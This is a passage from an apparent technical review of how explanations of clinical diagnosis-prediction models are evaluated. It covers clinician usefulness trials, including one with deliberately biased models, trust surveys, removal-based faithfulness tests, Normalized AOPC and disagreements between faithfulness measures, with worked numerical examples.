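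The reply is good, but it supports showing explanations to clinicians more than ranking explanations by plausibility. An odd explanation does not by itself show whether the model is faulty, the explanation misrepresents a sound model, or the model has found something real that the clinician did not expect. Testing faithfulness first would help to rule out a misleading explanation, and planting a known fault in the training data would show whether an explanation method can reveal it. Clinicians will also find some explanations odd because experts differ, given how often Li and colleagues' two annotators disagreed.

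Training a model to give plausible explanations makes those explanations less useful for spotting faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues' penalty pushes attention toward the words that a language model rates as relevant, whether or not the coding model relies on them. Because attention models mix information between neighboring words, a model could rely on a sprained ankle while highlighting kidney disease in the same sentence, and a clinician reading the highlights would see nothing to question.

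## Usefulness: scoring an explanation by the decisions clinicians make with it

An explanation can be faithful, short, editable and plausible without changing what a clinician does. Because an explanation is meant to help someone decide, researchers who score usefulness consider it good if it leads clinicians to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones more often than they would with the prediction alone.

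Suppose a model predicts heart failure for 100 patients, and 25 of them later develop it. For each patient, a clinician either dismisses the prediction or accepts it and orders a heart scan. The invented figures below show what might happen with no explanation, a merely persuasive one, and a useful one.

| | Right predictions accepted (of 25) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 75) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
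|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 20 | 45 | 65 | 50 |
| Useful explanation | 20 | 15 | 35 | 80 |

With the persuasive explanation, the clinician accepts 20 more predictions than with none, but 15 of those are wrong, so correct decisions fall. With the useful one, the clinician accepts ten fewer predictions and makes 20 more correct decisions. Because most listed diagnoses prove wrong, an explanation that improves decisions in this field may well make clinicians follow the model less. A researcher who measured only how often they followed it, or how much they trusted it, would rank these two explanations the wrong way round. (The last column treats both kinds of mistake as equal, though missing heart failure usually does more harm than an unneeded scan.)

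### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. The cheapest evaluations have no participants and use a formula as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as the faithfulness correlation or SHy's Complexity score.

At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what would change the output. The experiments with apartment prices and alien medicines used tasks like these.

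At the top level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's evaluation scheme, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this the strongest evidence because it directly tests what the system is built to do. They want these experiments to include human-written explanations as a baseline, to show how much a good one would have helped.

They do not ask every study to recruit doctors. They consider a formula most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, though it may also be suitable when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. Researchers in diagnosis prediction have mostly skipped this validation, including for SHy's scores.

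### A framework from FDA researchers

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, arranged four criteria in a fixed order. All four work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but they say the article reflects their own views, not the agency's policy. They wrote the article for medical images, where the usual explanation is a heatmap of the regions that influenced the model.

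| Criterion, in order | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Alter the image slightly, for example by rotating it or lowering the x-ray dose, and compare the heatmaps |
| Plausibility | Measure how much the highlighted region overlaps the region an expert marked |
| Fidelity | Scramble the model's parameters and check that the heatmap changes, or remove the highlighted region and check that the output changes |
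| Usefulness | Have clinicians do a task with and without the explanation, and compare their accuracy or speed |

Consistency corresponds to stability, and fidelity corresponds to faithfulness. Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. The heatmaps shifted noticeably with dose and rotation even though the model's accuracy held steady. They compared two heatmap methods, and Ablation CAM scored higher than Eigen CAM on plausibility and fidelity. They did not test usefulness, and they set no pass marks because they think each application has to justify its own.

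The order saves clinicians' time, since only methods that pass the first three tests reach them. But putting plausibility before fidelity has a drawback, as one of the framework's own examples shows. A model might tell sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this information would have high fidelity but low plausibility. Someone who applied the framework strictly would discard the method at the second step, before any clinician could use it to catch the faulty model.

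### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The best-known trial of usefulness tested whether explanations help clinicians catch such models. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article for the University of Michigan, where the team worked. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

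Each clinician judged two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a sound model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see a heatmap of the chest x-ray with each prediction.

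| What the clinician saw | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, but clinicians who saw them still lost most of the accuracy that the others lost. Their accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the others', a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but even at the top of that range the clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no model.

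Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over a bone is a very indirect sign that a model relies on age. An explanation that listed "age over 80" might have worked better, so the result may not apply to explanations that list diagnoses.

### Trials with patient records

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, came closest to diagnosis prediction. They gave healthcare workers forecasts of a patient's diagnosis, with and without an explanation, and measured how far the advice moved them:

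weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician first puts the woman's chance of heart failure at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. In the study, advice that came with an explanation carried more weight. Whether that is good depends on whether the advice was right. This measure ignores that, so the persuasive explanation in the invented example would score higher.

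He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, measured dosing accuracy. Eight clinicians worked through 40 records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and chose insulin doses unaided, with a model's recommended dose, or with the dose and an explanation. Junior clinicians dosed significantly more accurately with the explained system, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

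In an earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, using a screen designed to resemble a British hospital's records. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion plus a chart of the features behind it. The AI suggestions influenced the doses, but adding the chart did not increase their influence.

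Some of the same researchers then tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care physicians as they received safe and unsafe recommendations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that the physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations but spent no more time on the explanations that came with them. This casts doubt on the idea that explanations help doctors reject bad advice, since the physicians noticed something was wrong but did not look more at the explanations to find out what.

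### Trials with medical images

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports better decisions in 23 of 34 assessments. However, it rates only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI prediction (87.7%), and then with a heatmap as well (88.5%). The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

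Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a six-point gain for "explainable AI," although the explanation accounted for less than one point. To test an explanation, researchers have to compare it with the same prediction shown without an explanation. The neurosurgeons also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for part of either gain.

One recent trial did find a clear benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports 2,020 assessments by 101 radiologists, who diagnosed patients from short descriptions and images. Some saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model, some saw its five most likely diagnoses in order, and others saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, about seven percentage points ahead of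 those who saw the diagnosis alone.

Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) gave sonographers a model's predictions and then explanations of those predictions. The predictions improved the sonographers' estimates, but adding the explanations did not improve them significantly further on average, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without.

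### Trust ratings

Many studies only ask clinicians what they think of an explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read explanations of a model's heartbeat classifications, and 11 agreed that the explanation "increases trust." The paper calls this strong validation. But the cardiologists all read the same few explanations of representative heartbeats, and the study didn't measure whether they diagnosed patients more accurately. Explanations that were persuasive but not useful could have produced the same result.

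Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about four ways of explaining a model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. Fifteen preferred written reasons and 12 preferred LIME's highlighted words. Nobody ranked attention highlights first. Twenty-one complained that these highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some pointed out highlighted words such as "of" and "with."

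GPT-4 wrote the reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the inner workings of the model that made the prediction. The explanation clinicians liked best therefore could not show what the model relied on. Hou and Wang also removed obviously wrong or irrelevant content from the examples before the clinicians rated them, so the ratings don't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a bad explanation.

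Clinicians' opinions of explanations often do not match their behavior. In the prescribing experiment, how useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their doses. In the eye-tracking study, perceived usefulness did not correlate with how long doctors looked at the explanations. Explanations also do not reliably raise trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that adding explanations made no significant difference to clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Less experienced staff found the tool more helpful, with or without an explanation, which fits the results for junior clinicians choosing insulin doses.

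*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a review by Asan and colleagues, who argue that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. In the invented example, appropriate trust means accepting 20 of the 25 right predictions and only 15 of the 75 wrong ones.

### Do computed scores predict usefulness?

If a computed score reliably predicted better decisions, researchers could rely on it and run few trials. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025), a review of 62 studies, seems to offer evidence for part of this. It reports that clinicians' trust was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies that combined accurate models with explanation fidelity of at least 0.85 than in studies that had not scored their explanations.

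That comparison cannot show that fidelity raises trust. The studies without scores may also have had faithful explanations, and people may trust accurate models regardless of their explanations. The studies also used different measures, and a correlation of 0.85 does not mean the same as 0.85 on a measure of agreement between two models.

The numbers are also small. Only 16 of the 62 studies measured fidelity. Abbas and colleagues give the number that measured trust as nine in one place and 14 in another. They don't say how many studies measured both or give a margin of error for the difference. Although they call the review a meta-analysis in its subtitle, they explain in the methods section that the studies were too varied to pool their effects. Even a solid link to trust would not show whether clinicians made better decisions.

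Stradiotti and colleagues tested computed scores against people's ratings. They had football followers rate 1,050 SHAP explanations from a model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal, with five raters for each explanation. They then trained their system to tell the well-rated explanations from the others, using SHAP's weights together with scores for faithfulness and stability.

Stradiotti and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 for this system, which is weak but better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. The model's confidence in its own prediction did not predict the ratings (AUROC 0.46). Because the system combined the weights with the scores, its result doesn't show how much faithfulness or stability contributed. The raters flagged an average of 1.8 features as wrong in poorly rated explanations and 0.7 in the others, so they were probably judging plausibility. They also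 gave only opinions and made no decisions with the explanations.

He and colleagues measured both the plausibility of explanations and the decisions clinicians made with them. Three endocrinologists picked the three most influential factors in each of 40 cases, and the researchers counted how many of these the explanation method also ranked highly. The method fits a simple formula to the insulin model's outputs, with a penalty when the formula conflicts with medical rules from experts. With the penalty, the explanations agreed with the endocrinologists more often. But the main comparison in the dosing trial left out the version without the penalty, so it can't show whether the more plausible explanations led to better doses. The penalty may also have made the explanations less faithful, because it rewards agreement with the medical rules even when that makes the formula match the model less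 closely.

In a direct test outside medicine in 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen had people classify photographs with the help of a model and several kinds of explanation. The usual automatic scores for those explanations correlated poorly with how well people and the model did together.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed finding better proxies by building a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. Patterns in the table might then predict which methods suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be expensive to build, because every cell needs its own experiment.

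### The costs of testing with clinicians

Clinicians are scarce and busy, so most trials are small. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) compared three kinds of explanation for predictions of which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. It had ten clinicians, and only two of them volunteered to think aloud while using the explanations. A study with ten clinicians can detect only large effects. Even in the trial with 457 clinicians, the 2.3-point difference with heatmaps could have been due to chance.

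The cases are also artificial, since half of the predictions in the *JAMA* trial came from biased models, which should be far rarer in a hospital. Clinicians who see mostly good predictions may stop checking them, so explanations might matter less in practice than in the trial. But clinicians who use a tool every day may learn to read its explanations, which can't be seen in a single session.

Researchers studying diagnosis prediction could use real cases instead of inventing them. They could show clinicians a patient's earlier visits, hide the last one, and score the clinicians' forecasts against the diagnoses doctors recorded at that visit. They would still have to choose which decision the forecast should inform, because an explanation that helps a clinician choose a scan may not help with planning a discharge.

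Results also depend on how the explanation is presented. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting explanations from a simple method that removes one feature at a time more than explanations from SHAP. But much of the advantage came from a preference for text over charts, and format often mattered more than content.

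Lago and colleagues cite a similar case from image recognition. People took 140% longer to answer questions with one kind of diagram, but after its designers added interactive arrows, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. A trial may therefore find no benefit because it displayed a good explanation poorly.

Clinicians may not look at every explanation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV risk prediction, a clinician said they would open the explanation only if the prediction clashed with their own impression of the patient. Similarly, several cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) suggested showing SHAP first, with "what-if" explanations of how the prediction could change available for doubtful cases. Trials that show an explanation with every prediction don't test this selective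 use.

### The case for validating the model instead

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that hospitals should not expect current explanations to justify individual predictions. A heatmap shows which part of an x-ray influenced the prediction, but not what the model found there or whether that finding should have counted. Readers of the heatmap often assume that the model found what they would have looked for.

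The same applies to lists of diagnoses. A weight of 0.35 on the woman's kidney disease doesn't show whether the model treated it as a strain on her heart or as a sign that she is often in hospital. Ghassemi and colleagues would put the effort into testing models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already accepted part of this argument, since they think a system needs no explanation when its problem is well studied and the system has been validated in real use.

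The trials give this view considerable support. In most of them, the predictions helped clinicians more than the explanations did, and heatmaps did not stop biased models from misleading clinicians.

*Who moved my scan?* (2025) accepts that explained AI influences doctors no more than AI alone, but suggests that clinicians may want explanations more as liability rules develop, because someone has to be held responsible when a mistake harms a patient. That demand would not show that explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

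A better reply is that validation is never complete. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and that the system's target may leave out something important. Their example is a clinical system that controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. The pneumonia model's curves showed the asthma effect, which accuracy tests would have missed. But those curves explain the whole model, and Ghassemi and colleagues did not object to that kind of explanation.

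Validation is less helpful when a clinician disagrees with a prediction. It can show that the model is right for 80% of similar patients, but not whether this patient is one of the other 20%. An explanation could give the clinician a reason to overrule the model, such as a coding error the model relied on, but only if the explanation is faithful.

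## Whether removing diagnoses shows what the model relied on

Removal tests delete diagnoses and run the model again. Their defenders treat the change in the prediction as a direct measure of the deleted diagnoses' importance. Pereira and colleagues, for example, call the change after removing a feature "a direct estimate" of its influence.

Critics accept that deleting a diagnosis caused the change in the prediction, since nothing else in the record was different, but they dispute what the size of the change measures. The size depends on which other diagnoses remain and on how the model handles a record unlike those in its training data. It also depends on how the model combines its inputs, which matters when researchers compare the explanations of two models.

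### Diagnoses that stand in for each other

A hypothetical man's record has codes for type 2 diabetes, long-term insulin use, hypertension and asthma. A model gives him a 0.40 probability of chronic kidney disease at his next visit. Nearly everyone who takes insulin for years has diabetes, so the model can get much the same information from either the diabetes code or the insulin code.

| Codes removed | Fall in probability |
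|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.01 |
| Long-term insulin use | 0.01 |
| Diabetes and long-term insulin use | 0.25 |
| Hypertension | 0.05 |
| Asthma | 0.00 |

Someone who deleted one code at a time would conclude that hypertension matters most and that diabetes hardly matters. They would also prefer the wrong explanation. Below, explanation A puts most of its weight on diabetes and insulin, and explanation B puts most of it on hypertension. The last two columns show how well the weights correlate with the falls in probability, first for single codes and then for pairs. (The figures for pairs assume that the other effects simply add up.)

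| | Weights on diabetes, insulin, hypertension, asthma | Removing one code | Removing two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.74 |
| Explanation B | 0.14, 0.14, 0.72, 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

Removing several codes at once is the natural way to handle codes that carry the same information. Bhatt and colleagues proposed a correlation that does this with random sets of a fixed size, but someone has to choose that size. If diabetes appears at two visits and insulin at one, three codes carry the same information, and removing any two would leave it in the record. The number of possible sets also grows with their size, from 153 pairs to 816 triples for a patient with 18 past diagnoses.

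Sometimes no set of weights can satisfy a measure. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that responds if either of two features is present. One existing measure requires each feature's weight to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which is zero, and the two weights to add up to the effect of removing both, which is one. For the man with diabetes, the two weights would have to be 0.01 each and total 0.25. SHAP avoids the contradiction by splitting the joint effect, giving 0.125 to each code, although removing either code alone changes the prediction by only 0.01.

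Overlap is only one reason why predictions change unevenly as features are removed. *CID* (2025) lists interactions, correlations and non-linear models as possible causes. It uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to score feature-ranking methods on data that include a heart dataset.

Defenders can fairly reply that removing one code correctly measures how the prediction would change without it. If the man's diabetes code were a clerical error and his doctors deleted it, the prediction would fall by only 0.01. But that small drop is not evidence that the model ignores diabetes.

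Removing extracted groups does not necessarily solve the problem. If diabetes and insulin use were in the same phenotype, removing it would show their joint effect. But SHy's overlap penalty favors phenotypes with one diagnosis per visit, so two codes recorded at the same visit will tend to end up in different phenotypes, and removing either phenotype would leave the other code in place.

### Records unlike any the model has seen

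When a researcher blanks out part of a photograph, the resulting image is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The model may respond to the gray patch as much as to what is missing.

Text has the same problem. Edin and colleagues follow advice from Hase and colleagues (2021) and replace each deleted word with the marker that many language models learn to treat as a hidden word. One of their models, GPT-2, has no such marker, so they use its end-of-text marker instead. Removing a word can therefore mean different things for different models.

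Deleting inputs is less likely to produce unrealistic examples in hospital records. Removing hypertension from a list of 18 diagnoses leaves a realistic record, since doctors often omit codes. But some deletions can produce a contradiction. Without his diabetes code, the hypothetical man takes insulin for no recorded reason. Tests that keep only the selected diagnoses produce even less realistic records, because a patient with only two codes is unusual in data where visits average 13.

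Models differ in how much accuracy they lose when diagnoses are missing. Yu and colleagues hid 75% of the test patients' diagnoses at random to imitate incomplete records. On MIMIC-IV, this reduced Recall@20 by 25% for SHy and by 59% for another model, AdaCare. On MIMIC-III, it fell by 21% for both. A removal test that deleted most of a MIMIC-IV record would therefore find a steep fall for AdaCare whichever diagnoses the explanation had picked. The remedy is to also delete the same number of diagnoses at random and report how much further the prediction falls when the explanation chooses them.

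Replacing a value instead of deleting it can also produce an impossible record. Pereira and colleagues replace each feature with its average, which makes sense for blood pressure. For a diagnosis code, the average is the share of patients who have it, such as 0.3 for hypertension, but in a patient's record the code is either present or absent.

Stability tests that add random noise to codes have the same problem. *Explainability in action* cautions that its scores from such a test are not evidence of stability under realistic differences between patients.

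### Retraining the model

To address the off-distribution problem, Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the features that an explanation method ranked highest, retrained the image model on what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new model was trained on inputs without those features, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, adapted the idea to neural networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules drawn as atoms and the bonds between them. They show the need for it with a dataset in which the network's internal representations of the fragments that make a molecule toxic lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The network also classified these fragments as non-toxic, so an explanation that correctly picked one out would fail a sufficiency test.

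Their procedure removes the top 10% of links by importance from every graph, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs:

GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy after removing the top fraction t

A higher score means that the removed links were more informative. Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial graphs whose labels depended on a known pattern. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed irrelevant links first. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed steady when they removed irrelevant links first and dropped sharply once they had removed the most important 10%.

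Fine-tuning also changed which explanation methods scored well. Grad-CAM and Occlusion had the highest scores on the usual faithfulness measure for four of the six datasets, at least when the researchers set the weights of removed links to zero and left the rest of the graph intact. By the GInX score, removing links at random took away more information than removing the links either method chose.

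Retraining a diagnosis prediction model after removing diagnoses evaluates a new model rather than the original. Suppose the original model used the diabetes code and ignored the insulin code. After researchers delete diabetes from every record, the fine-tuned model can learn to use insulin instead, with little change in accuracy. The test would then rate diabetes as unimportant although the original model depended on it. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated links can hide each other's importance in this way until all of them are removed. On one set of molecules, the model still reached 85% accuracy after they removed half the links at random.

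Retraining is also slow because each explanation method needs a separate fine-tuned model at each of nine steps. Amara and colleagues recommend retraining for validating other measures, not for routine scoring.

Hase and colleagues proposed instead that the original training include inputs with parts missing. A research group could do this by hiding random codes while training a diagnosis prediction model. The group could then run the removal test on the model that doctors would use, and would have to train it only once. However, the hospital would get a somewhat different model, possibly a less accurate one. Hiding codes also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because the model can still infer diabetes from the insulin code.

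### Scores from different models

Edin and colleagues show that even perfect explanations can get different scores. They compare two simple models with four inputs, each of which adds up fixed contributions, so the correct explanation is known. Here the inputs are four diagnoses:

| | Contributions of the four diagnoses | Comprehensiveness of the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 |
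| Model 2 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 |

To compute the score, researchers remove the diagnoses in order of importance and average the total fall in output after each removal. For model 1, these falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Model 2 scores higher only because it relies on fewer diagnoses. Edin and colleagues think researchers should measure this separately, as conciseness.

The best possible score also depends on how the model combines its inputs. It is 0.60 for a model that needs only one diagnosis from each of two pairs, and 0.925 for a model that needs both diagnoses in a pair. Language models show similar gaps. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared such scores across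 models.

Their correction, Normalized AOPC, places a score between the lowest and highest that any ordering of the inputs could achieve on that model and that input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Normalizing often changed which models looked most faithful. On a set of news articles, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after normalization had a rank correlation of only 0.25 (1 would mean the same order). The ranking of explanation methods within a model hardly changed, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 across five datasets. Researchers who compare SHAP with LIME on one model can therefore usually use the raw scores.

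Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the inputs could be deleted, which is about six quadrillion orders for 18 diagnoses. Edin and colleagues also provide a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. At the setting that sufficed for most of their datasets, it would take under 2,000 model runs per patient, which is little compute because diagnosis prediction models are small. For the news articles, the search had to keep 200 times as many orders at each step, possibly because some words affect the prediction only when removed together. Hospital records may need an equally wide search.

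### The faithfulness scores for SHy

Yu and colleagues report correlations of 0.59 for SHy and 0.19 to 0.30 for four older models. Edin and colleagues suspect that correlations have the same weaknesses as the scores they studied themselves. The five correlations also cover different units, with an average of 17.7 diagnoses for RETAIN, AdaCare and Timeline, five phenotypes for SHy and a few visits for Dipole.

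A correlation over so few units varies a lot by chance. If the weights were unrelated to the model, one patient's correlation would have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of units. This is 0.24 for 18 diagnoses and 0.50 for five phenotypes. Assuming the weights and falls are roughly normally distributed, random weights would reach SHy's average of 0.59 for about 15% of patients with five phenotypes, but for only about 0.5% of patients with 18 diagnoses.

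Dipole's score is even harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues' 7,493 MIMIC-III patients have 19,894 visits in total, and each patient needs at least two, one to learn from and one to predict. At least a third of the patients must therefore have exactly one visit before the predicted one. For them, Dipole has a single weight and the correlation is undefined. For patients with two earlier visits, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. If every remaining patient had two, an average of 0.30 would mean that Dipole ranked the visits correctly for 65% of them and in reverse order for the rest.

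Correlations are also unstable when the weights are nearly equal, as they were in the versions of SHy with almost identical phenotypes. Suppose five phenotypes have weights of 0.201, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.199, and removing each one in turn lowers the prediction by 0.021, 0.020, 0.020, 0.020 and 0.019. The correlation is 1. Swapping the highest and lowest weights changes each by only 0.002, but the correlation becomes −1.

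Averaging over patients removes most of the random variation. Yu and colleagues tested on a tenth of the patients, about 750, so chance cannot explain a gap as large as 0.59 versus 0.30. But averaging does not remove systematic differences between the units. A SHy phenotype contains two diagnoses on average, so removing one should change the prediction more than removing a single code would. RETAIN's score is also lower when a patient has diabetes at both visits and either code can substitute for the other.

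SHy's arithmetic gives it another advantage. Its prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of the phenotypes' own predictions. If a researcher removes phenotype k and the other weights scale up to fill the gap, the prediction falls by:

αₖ(ŷₖ − ŷ) / (1 − αₖ)

Other things being equal, a larger weight αₖ means a larger change in the prediction. A phenotype with a weight of 0.40 moves the prediction almost four times as far as one with a weight of 0.15 if their own predictions differ equally from ŷ. This link between weight and effect is a merit of the design, but it covers only the last step of the computation, after message passing.

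A fairer comparison would delete the same number of diagnoses for each model, for example the diagnoses in SHy's highest-weighted phenotype and an equal number of RETAIN's highest-weighted diagnoses. Each fall could then be normalized by that model's own limits. SHy might well still score higher, since 0.59 is far above 0.19, but the published scores don't show by how much.

### Measures that disagree

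Even for a single model, which explanation scores best can depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues construct an example with four features. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two features with the highest weights.

| Weights on the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
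|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The top one exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its two highest-weighted features alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, because the first feature has a large effect only in combination with others. The example does not depend on the model behaving strangely, since adding a feature never lowers the score.

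To explain such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break eight measures into three choices. Whoever designs a measure has to choose the comparisons (which altered inputs to try), the assessment (what counts as a good response) and the aggregation (how to combine the results into one number). AOPC and comprehensiveness, for instance, assess the model's response in the same way and differ only in their comparisons. The eight measures fall into these groups:

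| What the explanation should do | Measures |
|---|---|
| Forecast the changes in the model's output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Name features whose removal or alteration changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Name features that support the output by themselves, or whose complement hardly matters | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, PGU |

(PGI and PGU add noise to the top-ranked features and to the remaining ones, respectively. Insertion AUC restores features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked.)

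Faithfulness measures have also disagreed on real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to attribution methods, describes earlier tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures correlated only weakly with each other, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

Pereira and colleagues scored three explanation methods on two faithfulness measures across 32 tabular datasets, not all of them medical, and averaged the results within bands of model accuracy. One of the methods, Feature Ablation, explains a prediction by removing one feature at a time. On the correlation that Yu and colleagues used for SHy, it averaged 0.79 to 0.99 depending on the accuracy band, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for a version of SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues attribute much of Feature Ablation's lead to the method and the measure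 doing nearly the same thing. The other measure removes features cumulatively, in order of importance, and on it the three methods differed by no more than about 0.04 in any band.

*Explainability in action* compares methods on four health datasets, which cover cesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. It applies SHAP, LIME and a rule-based method to the same random forest, so differences between models can't distort that comparison. However, its fidelity measure involves no removal. It checks whether the explanation adds up to the model's predicted probability:

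fidelity = 1 − |model's probability − explanation's probability|

SHAP gets a perfect score because its contributions add up exactly for this kind of model, while LIME scores lower. A perfect score does not show that SHAP has credited the right features. For the woman with diabetes and kidney disease, swapping the contributions of her kidney disease (+0.14) and her sprained ankle (−0.01) would not change the total, so the fidelity would stay the same.

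### Letting the use decide

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends scoring each method with several measures and reporting where the measures disagree. This is honest, but it does not help a hospital choose between two explanations. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because each tests a different reading of the explanation, not because of a dispute over what faithfulness means or an error in measuring it. The choice of measure should therefore depend on what people will use the explanation for.

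They test this view on American credit decisions. Lenders who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in score among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference depends partly on the setting. Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender turned this applicant down and should help them qualify next time. The bank's researchers allowed for such a reference but illustrated their procedure with a stronger applicant.

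The setting does not settle how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each interacting factor 2 points, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger the penalty, because correcting one changes nothing. So even in a setting with detailed regulations, the explanation's use settled only one of the two questions examined.

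Diagnosis prediction has no comparable rules, but a clinician's question can still narrow the choice. If a clinician suspects that the diabetes code is a clerical error, the relevant figure is 0.01, the result of removing that code alone. If the clinician suspects that another patient's chart was mixed in, the diabetes and insulin codes could both be wrong, and the relevant figure is 0.25, the result of removing both. A clinician who has time to confirm only two diagnoses needs to know whether those two would be enough to produce the prediction, which is a question of sufficiency.

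## Whether an uninformative explanation can score well

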